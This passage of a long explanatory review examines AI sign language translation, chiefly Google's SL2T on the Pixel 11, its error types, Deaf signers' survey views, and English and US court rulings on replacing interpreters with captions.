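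SL2T misread the rapidly fingerspelled "prey" as "grey" and produced "eats grey", which makes no sense, so almost any reader would suspect a mistake. It also left out the claws, which the interpreter showed with a classifier construction, so the comparison with the velociraptor now applies to the way the animal walks. This error is harder to spot because the sentence reads well to someone who has not seen the signing.

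A third error changed the tense, so "The games kicked off at 10:00am" became "Games start at 10 a.m." Google DeepMind attributes this to missing context. The error hardly matters in an article about rugby, but in a message to a colleague it could make a meeting that has already begun sound as if it hasn't started.

An average BLEURT score of 70 could describe a system that is slightly off in every sentence or one that is excellent in most and badly wrong in a few. The second system is more dangerous for a signer, because its accurate translations lead the signer to trust it. Five examples chosen by the developer cannot show how often each kind of error occurs, but they do show which kinds to check for. Google DeepMind lists rare signs, fast fingerspelling, passive constructions, classifier constructions and tense as remaining weak points. Fingerspelling is a particular worry in a pharmacy,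 where a signer may have to spell the name of a medicine.

Because SL2T does not use glosses, it could in principle learn that the tricycle passed on the left of the truck. The missing claws suggest that it does not yet do this reliably. Signapse, a British company that makes sign language technology, also says that classifiers and grammar that depends on position in space are still difficult for AI. These admissions are more believable than the companies' claims of success because both companies have a commercial interest in making the technology look good.

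### Checking the English before sending

A signer who uses Gboard has a chance to catch such mistakes, because the translation appears as text in the app, as it does when a hearing person dictates, and can be corrected before sending. This is a good safeguard for someone who reads English well and would probably notice that the claws were missing.

Checking the English translation for errors works least well for the people who have the most to gain from signing to a phone. A signer who finds English hard to write will often find it hard to read too, and may recognise every word of a translation without noticing that the tense is wrong. Signers' reading varied widely in the tests by McKee and colleagues, so many could probably check a short message and many others would struggle. Confident readers can type the message instead, but weak readers may have no good alternative and may send a mistranslation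 because it looks like proper English.

The feature may still be useful to confident readers. Google DeepMind says its testers found signing faster, more natural and more enjoyable than typing in English. It does not say how many testers there were, or whether the comparison included the time they spent correcting the English.

The check is also weaker face to face. Gangwar reports that the folding version of the Pixel 11 also shows the translation on its outer screen, so the other person can read it and answer. Google's short guide, *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11* (Yuan, 2026), describes the same arrangement. The pharmacist may therefore read a wrong sentence as soon as the signer does, or sooner if the signer is still looking at the pharmacist. The signer then has to notice the mistake, interrupt and sign the sentence again, and the pharmacist has to realise that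 the second version replaces the first.

Google DeepMind says that signers can ask Gemini to carry out tasks as well as answer questions, which creates another risk. If SL2T mistranslates a question, the odd answer will probably reveal the error, but if it mistranslates the date in a booking request, Gemini may book the wrong date. A signer who missed the mistake in the text would need a second chance to catch it, such as a confirmation that shows the date on a calendar.

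The phone could also sign the English back to the user, which would let weak readers check the meaning in their own language. But generated signing has its own errors, and a signer who saw a mistake would not know which of the two translations had caused it. Google DeepMind says it is working on generating sign language, so it may be able to try this.

### Low-stakes use and the advisory committee

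*Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’* (Glenn, 2026) describes a free tool for web searches, messages and similar purposes. The low-stakes limit is reasonable for a system that can drop part of a sentence without showing that anything is missing. A misread symptom could do much more harm than a bad web search, which wastes a few seconds.

Gboard is a general keyboard, so the same button is available whether the signer is writing to a friend about lunch or to a doctor about chest pain. The limit therefore depends largely on users knowing and following it. The person a signer is communicating with may never have heard of it. Schenck's article on the December expansion, written for a general audience, describes the phone as ready to serve as an "on-demand ASL interpreter". A receptionist who believed this might see no reason to book a human interpreter.

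Google set up an AI Sign Language Advisory Committee of Deaf organisations and specialists to guide how it releases the technology. The committee and Google jointly wrote an impact report on the abilities and limits of the first version of SL2T, and Google DeepMind plans to do the same for later major releases. The company says the committee directly influences its development priorities, but does not say whether the committee can delay or stop a release, which would be a better test of its power.

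Google DeepMind credits the idea for the project to Sam Sepah, a Deaf employee, and says it collected data with Deaf partners and evaluated the model in studies with Deaf users. By this account, Google has gone further than most developers towards the Deaf leadership that Desai and colleagues called for, though an advisory committee can be closely involved in a project without having much control over it.

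A report that a company writes with its own advisers is not an independent evaluation, even if everyone involved is honest. The field is small, and the same people often have several roles. Sepah also chairs the AI taskforce of the World Federation of the Deaf, according to RIT's *NTID Foundation Board*. This gives the federation a Deaf professional's knowledge of the technology, and there is no sign of anything improper. But if the federation evaluated SL2T, readers would want to know that the evaluators had no part in the product.

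### What a demonstration can show

Keverenge (2026), in *Pixel 11's sign language translation feature looks seriously useful in real-world demo*, describes a Reddit video in which the Pixel 11 keeps pace with a person signing and the English appears in Gboard. The video is useful evidence that the feature works outside Google's own presentation and that the delay is tolerable. Keverenge does not compare the English with what the person signed, so the video provides little evidence about the translation's accuracy. Someone who posts a video of a new phone is also likely to pick an attempt that went well.

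Fluent English easily impresses viewers who don't know ASL. Tanzer writes that exaggerated claims about sign language technology are common and frustrate the Deaf community. He mentions people who believed general-purpose models understood signing when the translations were completely wrong. SL2T is far better than those models, but a reviewer who doesn't know ASL still can't tell a correct translation from a plausible but wrong one.

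A convincing test would have signers use the phone as they normally do. Researchers could ask Deaf people to sign their own messages, one-handed, indoors and outdoors, and then have each person explain to another signer what they meant. Evaluators who know both languages would compare that explanation with the English translation. The participants should include left-handed people, late learners and signers who read little English.

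The researchers should record two error rates, one for the first translation and one for the message the signer sent. The difference would show how much the English preview helps. If strong readers caught most of the serious errors and weak readers caught few, Google would know that the preview protects only some of its users. Neither a single error rate for everyone nor another score on FLEURS-ASL would show this.

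### Signing for stations, broadcasts and websites

Slator's *Why Sign Language Translation Poses a Puzzle for AI* reports that Signapse, a text-to-sign company based in Surrey, England, has created synthetic signers for broadcasting, transport and websites. Signapse has deaf and hearing staff and works closely with Deaf organisations. Slator attributes the company's preference for synthetic signers over the more popular cartoon-like avatars to this consultation.

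A lifelike signer can still sign incorrectly, though it may well be more pleasant to watch. Its realism could even add to the false confidence that Liu and colleagues found among viewers of generated signing, but they did not test this.

Transport is probably the easiest of the three settings. Most station announcements follow a few patterns, such as "The train to York will leave from platform 4", with only the place, the number and the time changing. A Deaf translator could check every pattern and station name once, before passengers saw them. The company would then need to make sure that the signed pieces join smoothly and that the facial expression fits the whole sentence. This approach fails when an announcement doesn't fit any pattern, as may happen with an evacuation notice or a last-minute change, and these announcements matter most to a passenger who cannot hear the loudspeaker.

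Websites are harder because they contain long passages on any subject and change often. A council that adds generated signing to its housing pages would have to recheck the signing after each edit, or accept that some of it may be wrong. Live broadcasting leaves no time for checking, but a broadcaster could have a Deaf translator correct the signing in a recorded programme before transmission.

It therefore matters whether a Deaf translator has approved the signing a company sells or whether it goes straight from the software to the screen. Viewers and the managers who pay for the signing may not be able to tell the difference. Slator credits Signapse with consulting Deaf organisations, which can improve a product's design, but passengers can't tell from this whether anyone has checked a particular announcement.

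Signapse's marketing blog compares AI that reads signing to a hearing learner who knows the vocabulary but is not fluent. The company also lists regional dialects, individual styles, fast signing and poor lighting as problems. The blog is about software that recognises signs, not the synthetic signers, but regional dialect is a problem for both. If stations in Glasgow and London show the same synthetic signer, some passengers may see signs they would not use themselves.

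Before paying for any of these products, a transport company could show signed versions of a sample of its real announcements to Deaf passengers who have not seen the text, and ask them which platform to go to and when. This would take a few days and would show whether passengers can get the information they need from the signing.

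## What Deaf signers say in surveys and interviews

Most deaf people who have answered surveys about sign language technology want developers to build it, though many attach conditions. In *Nothing about us without us*, Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025) ran the most international of these surveys between June 2024 and May 2025. They contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries, posted in 39 Facebook groups, and offered the questions in ten written languages. Only 42 people answered, of whom 21 were deaf, 12 hard of hearing and nine hearing. Most of the deaf respondents had lived in North America or Europe, and 13 rated their signing at the highest level.

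Asked whether anyone should develop sign language technologies, 13 of the 21 deaf respondents said yes, one said no, and seven chose "other" and explained. Among the hard-of-hearing respondents, eight said yes and four chose "other". Some explanations included conditions. A deaf researcher who was "still back and forth" would agree if Deaf researchers took part at every step. Another respondent would reject technology made without deaf people but would probably accept a project led by deaf people.

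More of the deaf respondents worried about who controls and profits from the technology than about how well it works. Of the 21, 17 were concerned about hearing people making money from it, 15 about how few deaf people lead or contribute, and 11 about poor performance. But more than 80% expected the technology to make services more widely available.

Supporters and opponents sometimes both based their views on automatic captions. One respondent ignored YouTube until automatic captions made it usable, and expected machine signing to improve in the same way. Another had never used sign language technology but distrusted all of it because automatic captions were so inaccurate. Other supporters hoped for more independence when no interpreter is available, or thought the technology would make sign languages more visible. One critic suspected that automatic interpreting was meant to make things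 easier and cheaper for hearing people. Another feared that hearing people would make less effort to accommodate signers because they would think "there's an app for that".

Atwell and colleagues also suggest that people who see deafness as a cultural identity are more sceptical than those who see it as a disability, but their data hardly support this. Only two respondents saw deafness purely as a disability, and their experiences had made one more positive and the other more negative. Of the 13 who saw it purely as a cultural identity, ten wanted the technology developed, a higher proportion than among the 26 who saw it as both.

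### From the shop counter to the hospital

People's willingness to use automatic translation depends heavily on the setting. *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation* (Tran, Ladner and Bragg, 2023) surveyed 32 deaf and hard-of-hearing Americans, recruited through email lists and social media, and presented every question in both English and ASL video. All the participants were proficient in ASL, and it was a primary language for 26 of them. The table shows how willing they were to use automatic translation in each setting, and how accurate, smooth and fast they would need it to be.

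| Setting | Willingness to use it | Performance expected |
|---|---|---|
| Going into a business | Highest | Moderate |
| Self-service kiosk | Second highest | Among the lowest |
| Informal educational activity | Third highest | Moderate |
| School, college and similar settings | Among the three lowest | High |
| Medical appointment | Sharply divided | Highest |
| Mental healthcare | Among the three lowest, sharply divided | High |
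| Court and other legal settings | Moderate | High |

Ordering food is probably the clearest case for automatic translation. A restaurant customer can usually see that an order has gone wrong and correct it, and everyone in the survey was at least somewhat willing to use automatic translation in a business. Participants would also use it for informal learning, but they were reluctant to rely on it at school or college, where a mistake could affect a grade and a lesson lasts much longer than a purchase.

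In medical settings, most people rated their willingness to use software at either the lowest or the highest level, so an average would describe hardly anyone. Participants had also most often wanted an interpreter and been unable to get one in these settings. Some may have preferred a flawed translation to none, while others may have thought a mistake too dangerous. Tran and colleagues do not report whether the people who most often lacked interpreters were also the most willing to use software. That information would help to distinguish these explanations.

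The survey is less informative about courts, because "legal settings" could mean a murder trial or a question about a parking fine, and people might well answer differently for each. Participants set high standards for legal interpreting, and their willingness to use software for it fell between the extremes.

Most participants saw both benefits and dangers. Of the 32, 29 expected translation to become available in more places or at short notice, and 29 worried about hearing people profiting from ASL, so at least 26 must have chosen both. Twenty-eight feared that automatic translation might weaken their legal right to other forms of support. Someone could use an app to buy coffee and oppose its use in a hospital without contradicting themselves.

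Atwell and colleagues later found similar worries about profit and Deaf leadership, but the two surveys are not fully independent. Atwell's team based its list of concerns on the one Tran's team used, and people are more likely to report a worry when a survey lists it.

Two of Tran and colleagues' conclusions contradict their own figures. They write that participants cared more about smooth signing from software than from human interpreters, but the average importance ratings are 4.1 for software and 4.5 for interpreters. They also write that people who already knew about automatic translation had fewer concerns, but this group averaged 32.7 concerns and everyone else averaged 26.6. Unless the team swapped these last two averages by mistake, the survey gives no reason to expect that teaching people about the technology would reassure them.

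### When no interpreter is available

Nine of Atwell and colleagues' respondents described problems getting an interpreter. One had been unable to participate fully in discussions and thought sign language technology could have made full participation possible. Another complained about high interpreting fees and said a lack of interpreters had cut the whole family off from services, including hearing children when they were young. For people who can't get an interpreter, the realistic alternative to software may be writing notes, relying on a relative or going without.

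People who can get an interpreter have more to lose if technology replaces interpreters. Two of the 42 respondents, answering an open question about their experiences, said explicitly that technology should add to human interpreting without replacing it. Others might agree, but nobody asked all of them directly.

Some respondents based their views on video remote interpreting, in which a human interpreter appears on a screen. One liked it because asking for an in-person interpreter can delay a doctor's appointment. Four described technical problems such as slow internet connections. Another said a hospital expected a friend with cancer to watch the screen while in extreme pain. A patient who is lying down or in pain would find it just as hard to watch a signing avatar or sign to a phone camera. These accounts are about human interpreters, so they don't show how accurately software translates.

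Neither survey asked people to rate the same appointment with and without an interpreter available, so it is hard to tell what support for the technology means. A person who would use an app in a hospital may prefer it to an interpreter, or may have learned not to expect an interpreter.

Users of ASL interpreting have also raised questions that accuracy tests would not cover. *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI*, a press release from the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting, describes a report on their views, in which they gave almost as much attention to the social side of interpreting as to the quality of the technology. For example, a person in a conversation has to know when to ask a question and what to do after noticing that the other person has misunderstood. An interpreter can help with this, but an app that only translates leaves it to the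 signer and a hearing person who may never have met a signer before.

The Advisory Group's work is useful for identifying such issues but not for measuring opinion. The study began in November 2023 and was published in March 2024, according to the SAFE-AI Task Force (2024), a coalition concerned with AI in interpreting. The press release describes it as a survey in one place and a qualitative study of deaf people's discussions in another, and gives no percentages or number of participants. The task force's later announcement of its AI interpreting guidance mentions "over 9,400 data points", but these come from a separate survey by the research firm CSA Research, which covered many languages and included interpreting providers as well as users.

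### Which direction comes first

Kamikubo, Glasser and colleagues (2025) surveyed ten ASL signers in the United States for *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI*, recruiting them through Deaf email lists, social media and personal contacts. Nine wanted developers to work on real-time translation from signing into speech or text, but only five wanted real-time translation in the other direction.

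Kamikubo and colleagues suggest that signers prefer sign-to-text translation because automatic captions already give them some access to what hearing people say, while signing avatars have a poor reputation. Google's decision to release sign-to-text first fits this preference.

But all ten signers had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about 23% of deaf adults in the United States. Captions probably work better for them than for signers who read little English, some of whom might rank text-to-sign first. Participants in the survey by Tran and colleagues also gave low priority to help with reading English, scoring it 3.3 out of 5, though the top score, for going into a business, was not much higher at 3.9. Between 30% and 50% of each group of Atwell's respondents considered having to read less a benefit. None of the teams reports these preferences by reading level.

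Signers also had clear preferences about the form of the technology. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 29 of the 32 participants said they would be comfortable with a phone app, while only six would wear signing gloves. Twenty-five wanted any signing avatar to look like a real person, and three did not want an avatar at all. More than half wanted to be able to change the avatar's speed, facial expressions and dialect. These settings would be possible on a phone but not on a shared screen in a railway station.

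Some deaf people communicate every day in ways that do not fit neatly into either direction of translation. Tang and Piper (2026), in *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies*, interviewed 13 deaf people in China who make signed videos for both deaf and hearing viewers. These creators often combined signing with speech, captions and images in the same video, and adapted cultural references as well as words. A system that turned the signing into a single line of Chinese would lose much of this.

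Tang and Piper link deaf people's resistance to translation technology to a long history of products that oversimplified signing. They mention an online deaf community that for years banned posts proposing inventions to "help" deaf people. They also acknowledge that some deaf people hope AI will reduce the work of booking and dealing with interpreters. But their interviews were about how the creators translate, so they do not show how many creators would adopt or refuse an app.

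### Chatbots as a writing aid

The best evidence from people who had used a finished product is about chatbots such as ChatGPT. Huffman, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *We do use it, but not how hearing people think*, surveyed 80 deaf and hard-of-hearing people in the United States and interviewed 11, two of whom also took the survey. They recruited through social media, email lists, a Deaf organisation and a university. The survey was in English and ASL, and people could answer open questions by uploading a signed video. ASL was the main language of 52 participants.

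Sixty-eight of the 80 had used a chatbot. More than half of these users said it made their written English more fluent, and 59% were satisfied with its help in improving their English. Several described years of criticism for writing English with ASL grammar. One never finished college English after teachers kept getting angry about missing endings and commas. This person was less embarrassed to be corrected by a chatbot than by a tutor.

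ChatGPT helped participants with tone as well as grammar. One participant, who had spent 15 years away from hearing relatives because of communication difficulties, typed out angry messages in full after returning and asked ChatGPT to make them "casual but sound firm", which led to fewer arguments. Another used it to make emails more polite when raising access problems at work. Deaf people often value directness that hearing colleagues can find blunt. A chatbot can spare them some of the effort of adjusting their tone, but it also leaves hearing colleagues with little reason to change their own expectations.

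Ten of the 68 users felt anxious every day or week when writing to hearing people without a chatbot, compared with four when using one. The overall fall in anxiety was statistically significant. Comfort with written English rose from 3.6 to 4.0 out of 5 among people who mainly used ASL and fell slightly among those who mainly used English, but the overall change was not significant. Participants reported their feelings with and without a chatbot in the same survey, so the results reflect changes they perceived rather than changes measured by comparing answers from before and after.

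Users struggled mainly with having to write to the chatbot in English. Thirty of the 68 participants had trouble composing good prompts, and 15 complained of limited sign language support. Participants with strong English also worried that others would trust the output automatically. Signers who check a translation in Gboard face the same problem.

Some participants suggested that chatbots should understand ASL glosses or reply in ASL word order. Huffman and colleagues call training on glosses a practical first step. This training might make prompts easier to write, but a reply in glosses would still be far from a reply in ASL.

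Students in another study, *LLM-Powered AI Tutors with Personas for d/Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Online Learners* (2024), ran into the same limitation with AI tutors. Three participants asked for an explanation in ASL, but GPT-4o, the model behind the tutors, could not produce video. Instead, it described in writing how to make certain signs and suggested looking for videos. Google's Gboard now lets some signers ask Gemini a question in ASL, but Gemini does not sign the answer.

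### What developers ask and what signers ask

Kamikubo and colleagues also surveyed 35 machine learning practitioners, 19 of whom had worked on sign language. The practitioners' most popular topic was software that understands ASL grammar and vocabulary, which 57% of them chose, compared with only one of the ten signers. The two groups may disagree less than this suggests, because a developer may see grammar as a step towards translation, while a signer may choose the finished tool. The practitioners also rated body posture as less important for recognising signs than the signers did (3.9 versus 4.7 out of 5). This disagreement is more practical, because a developer who considers posture unimportant might leave it out of the data.

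Many practitioners held mistaken beliefs about deaf people. About a quarter thought ASL was a universal language, and about a third thought most deaf people could lip-read well enough to communicate. Sixty per cent did not recognise that most deaf people who sign are bilingual, although whether they are depends partly on how well someone must know a second language to count as bilingual. Practitioners with sign language experience tended to score higher on these questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. With groups of 19 and 16, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

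The practitioners' answers may also be old. A call for participants from Kamikubo, Bragg and colleagues gave the deadline as Tuesday 23 August, and that date fell on a Tuesday in 2022. If that was the year, the practitioners answered before ChatGPT was released and about three years before the paper was published. Some of them will have learned more about Deaf culture since then, and many new people will have entered the field.

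In a second study, the team paired eight deaf or hard-of-hearing ASL experts with eight machine learning experts for two-hour interpreted video calls. Each pair imagined starting a sign language AI project and wrote down questions to discuss. Four of the ASL experts and one of the machine learning experts raised benefits or ethics. The ASL experts asked who would pay for the technology, when signers would test it and who should regulate it in the long term. The machine learning experts asked more about specific uses, technical limits and what the project would deliver first.

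One signer, an ASL expert, warned that AI "could be a form of genocide". The signer explained that Deaf people value the diversity of their signing but already change how they sign so that human interpreters can understand them, and asked what would happen with AI. The word is extreme, but the concern is reasonable, because if an app understands only some ways of signing, its users have a reason to drop the others.

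Some of the machine learning experts questioned whether technology was the answer. One asked "Why do we need AI for this?" and another asked about alternatives. One of them also said that clear uses for the technology could only come from deaf people's experience, which almost nobody in the field has. Because both groups were on the call, each could raise questions the other had missed.

Involving deaf people in a project does not guarantee them much influence over it. De Meulder, Van Landuyt and Omardeen (2024), in *Lessons in co-creation*, describe how the European Union of the Deaf took part in large projects dominated by hearing academics and developers. They report power imbalances and tokenism, and ask project leaders to recognise the often invisible work of deaf partners. These problems may help explain why so many survey respondents wanted deaf people to lead projects.

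Atwell and colleagues call for the same thing. Alikhani, one of the team, told Northeastern University (2026) that the community should decide what counts as success, "not just a number or an accuracy rate". The researchers disclose that they are all hearing, though they had studied sign languages and worked with deaf researchers. Deaf researchers might still have asked different questions or received franker answers.

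### Who answered, and when

The four surveys with published figures had 155 deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents between them, and some people may have answered more than one.

| Survey | Deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents | Language of the questions | Date of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atwell and colleagues | 33, in several countries | Ten written languages | June 2024 to May 2025 |
| Tran and colleagues | 32, in the United States | English and ASL | 2023 or earlier |
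| Huffman and colleagues | 80, in the United States | English and ASL | 2024 or earlier |
| Kamikubo and colleagues | 10 signers, in the United States | Not stated | 2025 or earlier |

Such small samples leave a wide margin of error. Even if Atwell's 21 deaf respondents had been a random sample, 13 supporters would be compatible with anything from about 40% to 80% support among deaf people generally. But all four teams relied on volunteers, who probably cared more about the subject than most people, whether they were hopeful or angry. People who reject the whole idea may also ignore a survey about it, so the single outright "no" does not show that opposition is rare.

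Written questions probably excluded some of the signers with the most to gain. Atwell's team simplified the consent form after hearing that people less comfortable with written language found it hard, but the survey remained in writing. Signed questions help but do not remove every barrier. Some of Huffman's participants struggled to upload videos, and one asked for a video call instead. Both surveys with ASL questions were online, so they were least likely to reach older people and others who seldom use the internet.

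Writing can distort the answers of confident bilinguals too. In the paired sessions, an ASL expert wanted to ask whether a project should focus on the people, how the technology works, or how to present it to the community. In writing, this became "Is it the people, function, or exposure?" The researchers recovered the original meaning from a recording of the signing, which a survey team with only written answers would not have.

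All four surveys also came before Google released SL2T in August 2026. Tran and colleagues told participants that automatic translation did not yet work well enough for everyday use, so participants were rating their willingness to use a future product they had to imagine. A signer who was willing to use it in shops might give up after it got two orders wrong, and one who distrusted the idea might change their mind after a phone translated a message correctly.

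## Laws, contracts and the replacement of interpreters

Signers can refuse to use an app, but hospitals and government departments usually decide which services they provide, within limits set by disability law. Courts in England and the United States have considered whether text can replace signing at government briefings. Both cases concerned viewers whose main language is a sign language, though neither involved AI translation.

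### Two COVID briefings in England

The British government began holding televised COVID-19 briefings in March 2020. The BBC provided live subtitles from the start and, from 16 March, an interpreter on its news channel. But no channel had an interpreter on 21 September and 12 October 2020, when scientific and medical advisers presented data on the pandemic. Katherine Rowley, a Deaf actor and writer who uses BSL, took the government to court after trying to watch both briefings. She was pregnant and living alone at the time, and is dyslexic and partially sighted.

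In *Rowley v Minister for the Cabinet Office* (Fordham, 2021), the judge applied the Equality Act 2010, which requires service providers to take reasonable steps to supply an aid if disabled people would be at a substantial disadvantage without it. "Substantial" means only "more than minor or trivial", and both subtitles and interpreters count as aids. Earlier judgments had established that the aim is to bring disabled people's access as close as reasonably possible to everyone else's, so providing some access is not enough.

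The two sides disagreed about whose disadvantage the court should consider. The government's barrister proposed considering people with hearing impairments in general. Fordham preferred to consider Deaf BSL users, though he did not think the choice would change the result. The choice could matter in a closer case, because subtitles work much better for most people with hearing loss than for many signers.

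Fordham accepted evidence that many deaf readers have a reading age of 8 to 11. One of the articles cited in support relied partly on a 2000 study by Traxler, and researchers now dispute how that study is used. The government offered no better evidence, but a future defendant might do so, because McKee and colleagues found stronger average reading among American signers. However, a claimant only has to show that signers as a group face a more than trivial disadvantage, and the wide variation in McKee's results would support that.

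The government lost on the two briefings. According to the case summary *Rowley, Regina (on The Application of) v Minister for The Cabinet Office*, the briefings were discriminatory but the discrimination was not continuing, and a county court was to assess damages. Rowley had also wanted interpreters to stand beside the speakers, as they did at Scottish and Welsh briefings. After the ruling, the Cabinet Office told The Independent it was pleased that the court had found its use of on-screen interpreters lawful.

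### The White House briefings

In January 2025 the White House ended four years of ASL interpretation at its press briefings. Briefings still generally had captions, and transcripts followed. The National Association of the Deaf (NAD), a US rights organisation, and Derrick Ford, a deaf ASL user with limited English, sued in May. Ford had tried watching with captions but could not understand much of what people said.

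In *National Association of the Deaf (NAD) v. Trump* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on 4 November that the plaintiffs were likely to win. The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 requires federal agencies to give disabled people "meaningful access" to their activities. The government argued that captions and transcripts were sufficient. Ali replied that transcribing briefings into a language that Ford, one of the plaintiffs, and many NAD members did not know could "hardly be called an accommodation at all".

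The government's lawyers argued that sharing a platform with interpreters would intrude on the president's control of his message and image, as PBS reported in *Sign language services intrude on Trump's ability to control his image*. They did not argue that interpreting would be expensive or impractical. Ali found the argument about image "puzzling", since a remote interpreter would not be on the platform. The White House had previously arranged for interpreters to work remotely and appear in a corner of the video.

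The order covers only briefings by the president and the press secretary. The NAD had also asked for interpreters at events held by the vice president and the first and second ladies, and on every White House video. It wanted the interpreter to fill at least a third of the screen's width. Ali found too little evidence to order these measures at that stage. He later refused a White House request to exempt briefings announced less than 24 hours in advance, according to the NAD's *Update on White House ASL Access* (2025).

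The government appealed on 10 November 2025 and filed its main brief in March 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Association of the Deaf v. Trump*. By 2 June 2026 the appeal court had not scheduled oral argument. One of the government's arguments is that courts have no power to enforce this part of the Act, according to the ACLU of DC's *National Association of the Deaf v. Trump* (2026). If the government wins on that point, signers will not be able to ask a court to act on the finding that captions are inadequate.

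Court victories have not permanently secured sign language interpreting. The NAD had won a similar order for COVID briefings in 2020, and the White House then adopted the broader policy, but dropped it in 2025. In Britain, a member of the government's BSL Advisory Board told Parliament in September 2025 that announcements, press conferences and briefings from the prime minister's office had no interpreting service.

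### How the rulings might apply to AI

Neither government seriously contested the evidence about reading. A better-prepared defendant could cite the classroom experiments in which deaf students learned as much from live text as from an interpreter. Most of those students could read well enough to follow the text, so the results would not refute a claim by someone like Ford, but they might still persuade a judge who saw only the averages.

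A realistic synthetic signer would be a harder legal case than captions, because the information would at least be in a sign language. The American order requires "a qualified interpreter", which an avatar presumably is not. English law is more flexible, since it requires providers to take reasonable steps to make information accessible. An avatar that Deaf viewers reliably understood might meet that requirement, but it would be hard to argue that the system Liu and colleagues tested does, since viewers usually misunderstood it.

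An older case that Fordham discusses suggests how judges might treat a cheaper substitute. The Royal Bank of Scotland told wheelchair users who could not enter its main Sheffield branch to use the internet, the telephone or other branches. The courts ordered it to install a lift and awarded the claimant £6,500. A hospital that offers an app instead of an interpreter could face the same objection, that a different and lesser service is not equal access.

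In the other case, police searched a deaf man's home without an interpreter, using gestures, lip-reading and written notes. The Court of Appeal found that the police had failed in their duty but awarded no damages, because the man had been able to communicate effectively. A signer who gets through an appointment with an app might likewise prove a breach of the law but receive no compensation, which would give the hospital less reason to change.

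### Replacing interpreters to save money

The White House case is a documented example of an institution withdrawing interpreters and relying on text. The government made no argument about cost, and it did not replace the interpreters with AI translation.

In *BSL Is Not for Sale*, Hickman, Hagerty and Powell (2025) predict that AI could start a cycle of replacement. They expect public bodies to buy AI because interpreters seem scarce. Demand for interpreters would then fall, and some would leave public service work. When the AI could not handle a difficult conversation, too few interpreters would remain to step in, and the shortage would seem to justify buying more AI.

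Part of this mechanism already exists without AI. Hickman and colleagues report that low rates in public contracts and restrictive rules for Access to Work, a government scheme that funds support for disabled employees, drive qualified interpreters away. But they do not identify a public body that has replaced its interpreters with AI. They mostly describe AI being used to translate prepared material, such as maps of rail disruption and websites for schools and the health service. Much of this material probably had no signing before, so translating it would not take work from an interpreter.

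The prediction is plausible where an interpreter now works and a manager could save the fee. Researchers could test it by comparing interpreter bookings before and after hospitals introduce a translation app. A fall in bookings alone would not show harm, because some patients might prefer the app. The researchers would also need to ask patients what they had requested and what the hospital had offered.

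### Moving the work onto the Deaf person

When an institution provides text instead of signing, the signer has to translate it. Ford's difficulty with the captions is direct evidence of this, though from only one viewer. Signers who can read English can also face this burden. Rebecca Mansell, chief executive of the British Deaf Association (BDA), told the UK parliament's Women and Equalities Committee, in *Access to British Sign Language* (2025), that she can read English but needs signing to feel fully involved, partly because subtitles lose the speaker's tone.

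Signers who use sign-to-text software have to check and correct its English themselves, whereas a human interpreter who is unsure of a sign can ask. The checking and correcting is extra work for signers, but nobody has published figures on how long it takes.

When access fails, Deaf people have to do more work to get it put right. Jo Atkinson, a clinical neuropsychologist and member of the BSL Advisory Board, told the committee that Deaf people cannot use BSL to make complaints or bring legal challenges. Rowley contacted her solicitor through a video service that connects signers to an interpreter, who speaks to the other person by phone. A patient misled by a hospital's translation app might have to explain the error in written English, which the app was meant to help them avoid.

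### Narrowing signing to what software handles

Signers already adjust to human interpreters, as one signer told Kamikubo and colleagues, and they might do the same for software. They could slow down, avoid a regional sign or replace a classifier construction with a string of dictionary signs, much as users of speech recognition speak more distinctly to a machine. The greater worry is that the habit would spread to conversations between Deaf people, though there is no documented case yet.

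Hickman and colleagues also worry that hearing viewers who know little BSL and see a synthetic signer at every station may take its limited signing for the whole language. Atkinson warned the committee against "London-centric" AI that ignores regional variation. The limited datasets behind current systems give good reason for concern, but they do not show that anyone's signing or opinion of BSL has changed.

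The most serious prediction is about young deaf children whose parents do not sign. Atkinson told the committee that deaf children are arriving at school without language and already far behind. Hickman and colleagues fear that public services might give such families an AI tool in place of fluent signers. The harm from having too little language in early childhood is well established, but AI has not yet been shown to cause it. An app might help if parents used it to practise between lessons, but it would be much more dangerous if a council bought it instead of sending a Deaf teacher to the family's home, because a small child needs a person who responds to them.

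### Using signers' videos

Between 2008 and 2011, a publicly funded project filmed deaf signers across Britain for the BSL Corpus, which was intended for linguistic research and as a record of regional signing. AI projects, including some on sign language recognition, have since used the corpus in ways the people filmed could hardly have expected in 2008.

Hickman and colleagues use the corpus to ask how consent should work when a new technology creates uses that contributors did not foresee. They do not claim that anyone broke the terms of the original consent, and they note that the project followed established ethical procedures. AI researchers did reuse the videos, but whether they had valid consent depends on what the contributors agreed to, which Hickman and colleagues do not examine.

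Consent is even less clear for videos taken from the web, because their owners may never have agreed to any research. Deleting a video keeps it out of later downloads of YouTube-ASL but does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Using pose landmarks hides a signer's face but does not give the signer a say in whether a company may build a product from the signing.

When public bodies buy software, they could use the contract to require the supplier to list its sources of signing data, show what the signers agreed to and explain how a signer could withdraw. If Google offered SL2T to public bodies, for example, a buyer could ask how much of the training data came from Google's Deaf partners and make an answer a condition of sale.

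### How public bodies buy sign language AI

*BSL Is Not for Sale* came from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge. Hickman and colleagues drew on existing research in linguistics, Deaf studies, responsible AI and public administration. They did not survey public bodies or examine a sample of contracts. Their conclusion that buyers routinely exclude Deaf expertise may well be right, but their evidence doesn't show how often this happens.

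One company showed its sign language AI to ministers and Deaf organisations at a government meeting. The output looked functional to people who did not know BSL, but it did not meet basic standards of communication. Another developer asked Deaf users to judge an avatar's appearance separately from whether they understood its signs. Hickman and colleagues object that form and meaning are inseparable in BSL. A face or hand that looks wrong can change the meaning, but their claim is slightly too strong, since a viewer can find an avatar ugly and still understand it.

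Their proposals cover the whole process, from the decision to buy to the years after a system goes live.

| Who would act | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Purchasing teams | Set standards for BSL, involve Deaf linguists in design and testing, and make suppliers disclose training data |
| Purchasing teams | Carry out an impact assessment with Deaf experts, including whether AI is suitable at all |
| Purchasing teams | Judge bidders partly on their work with Deaf communities and their employment of Deaf people |
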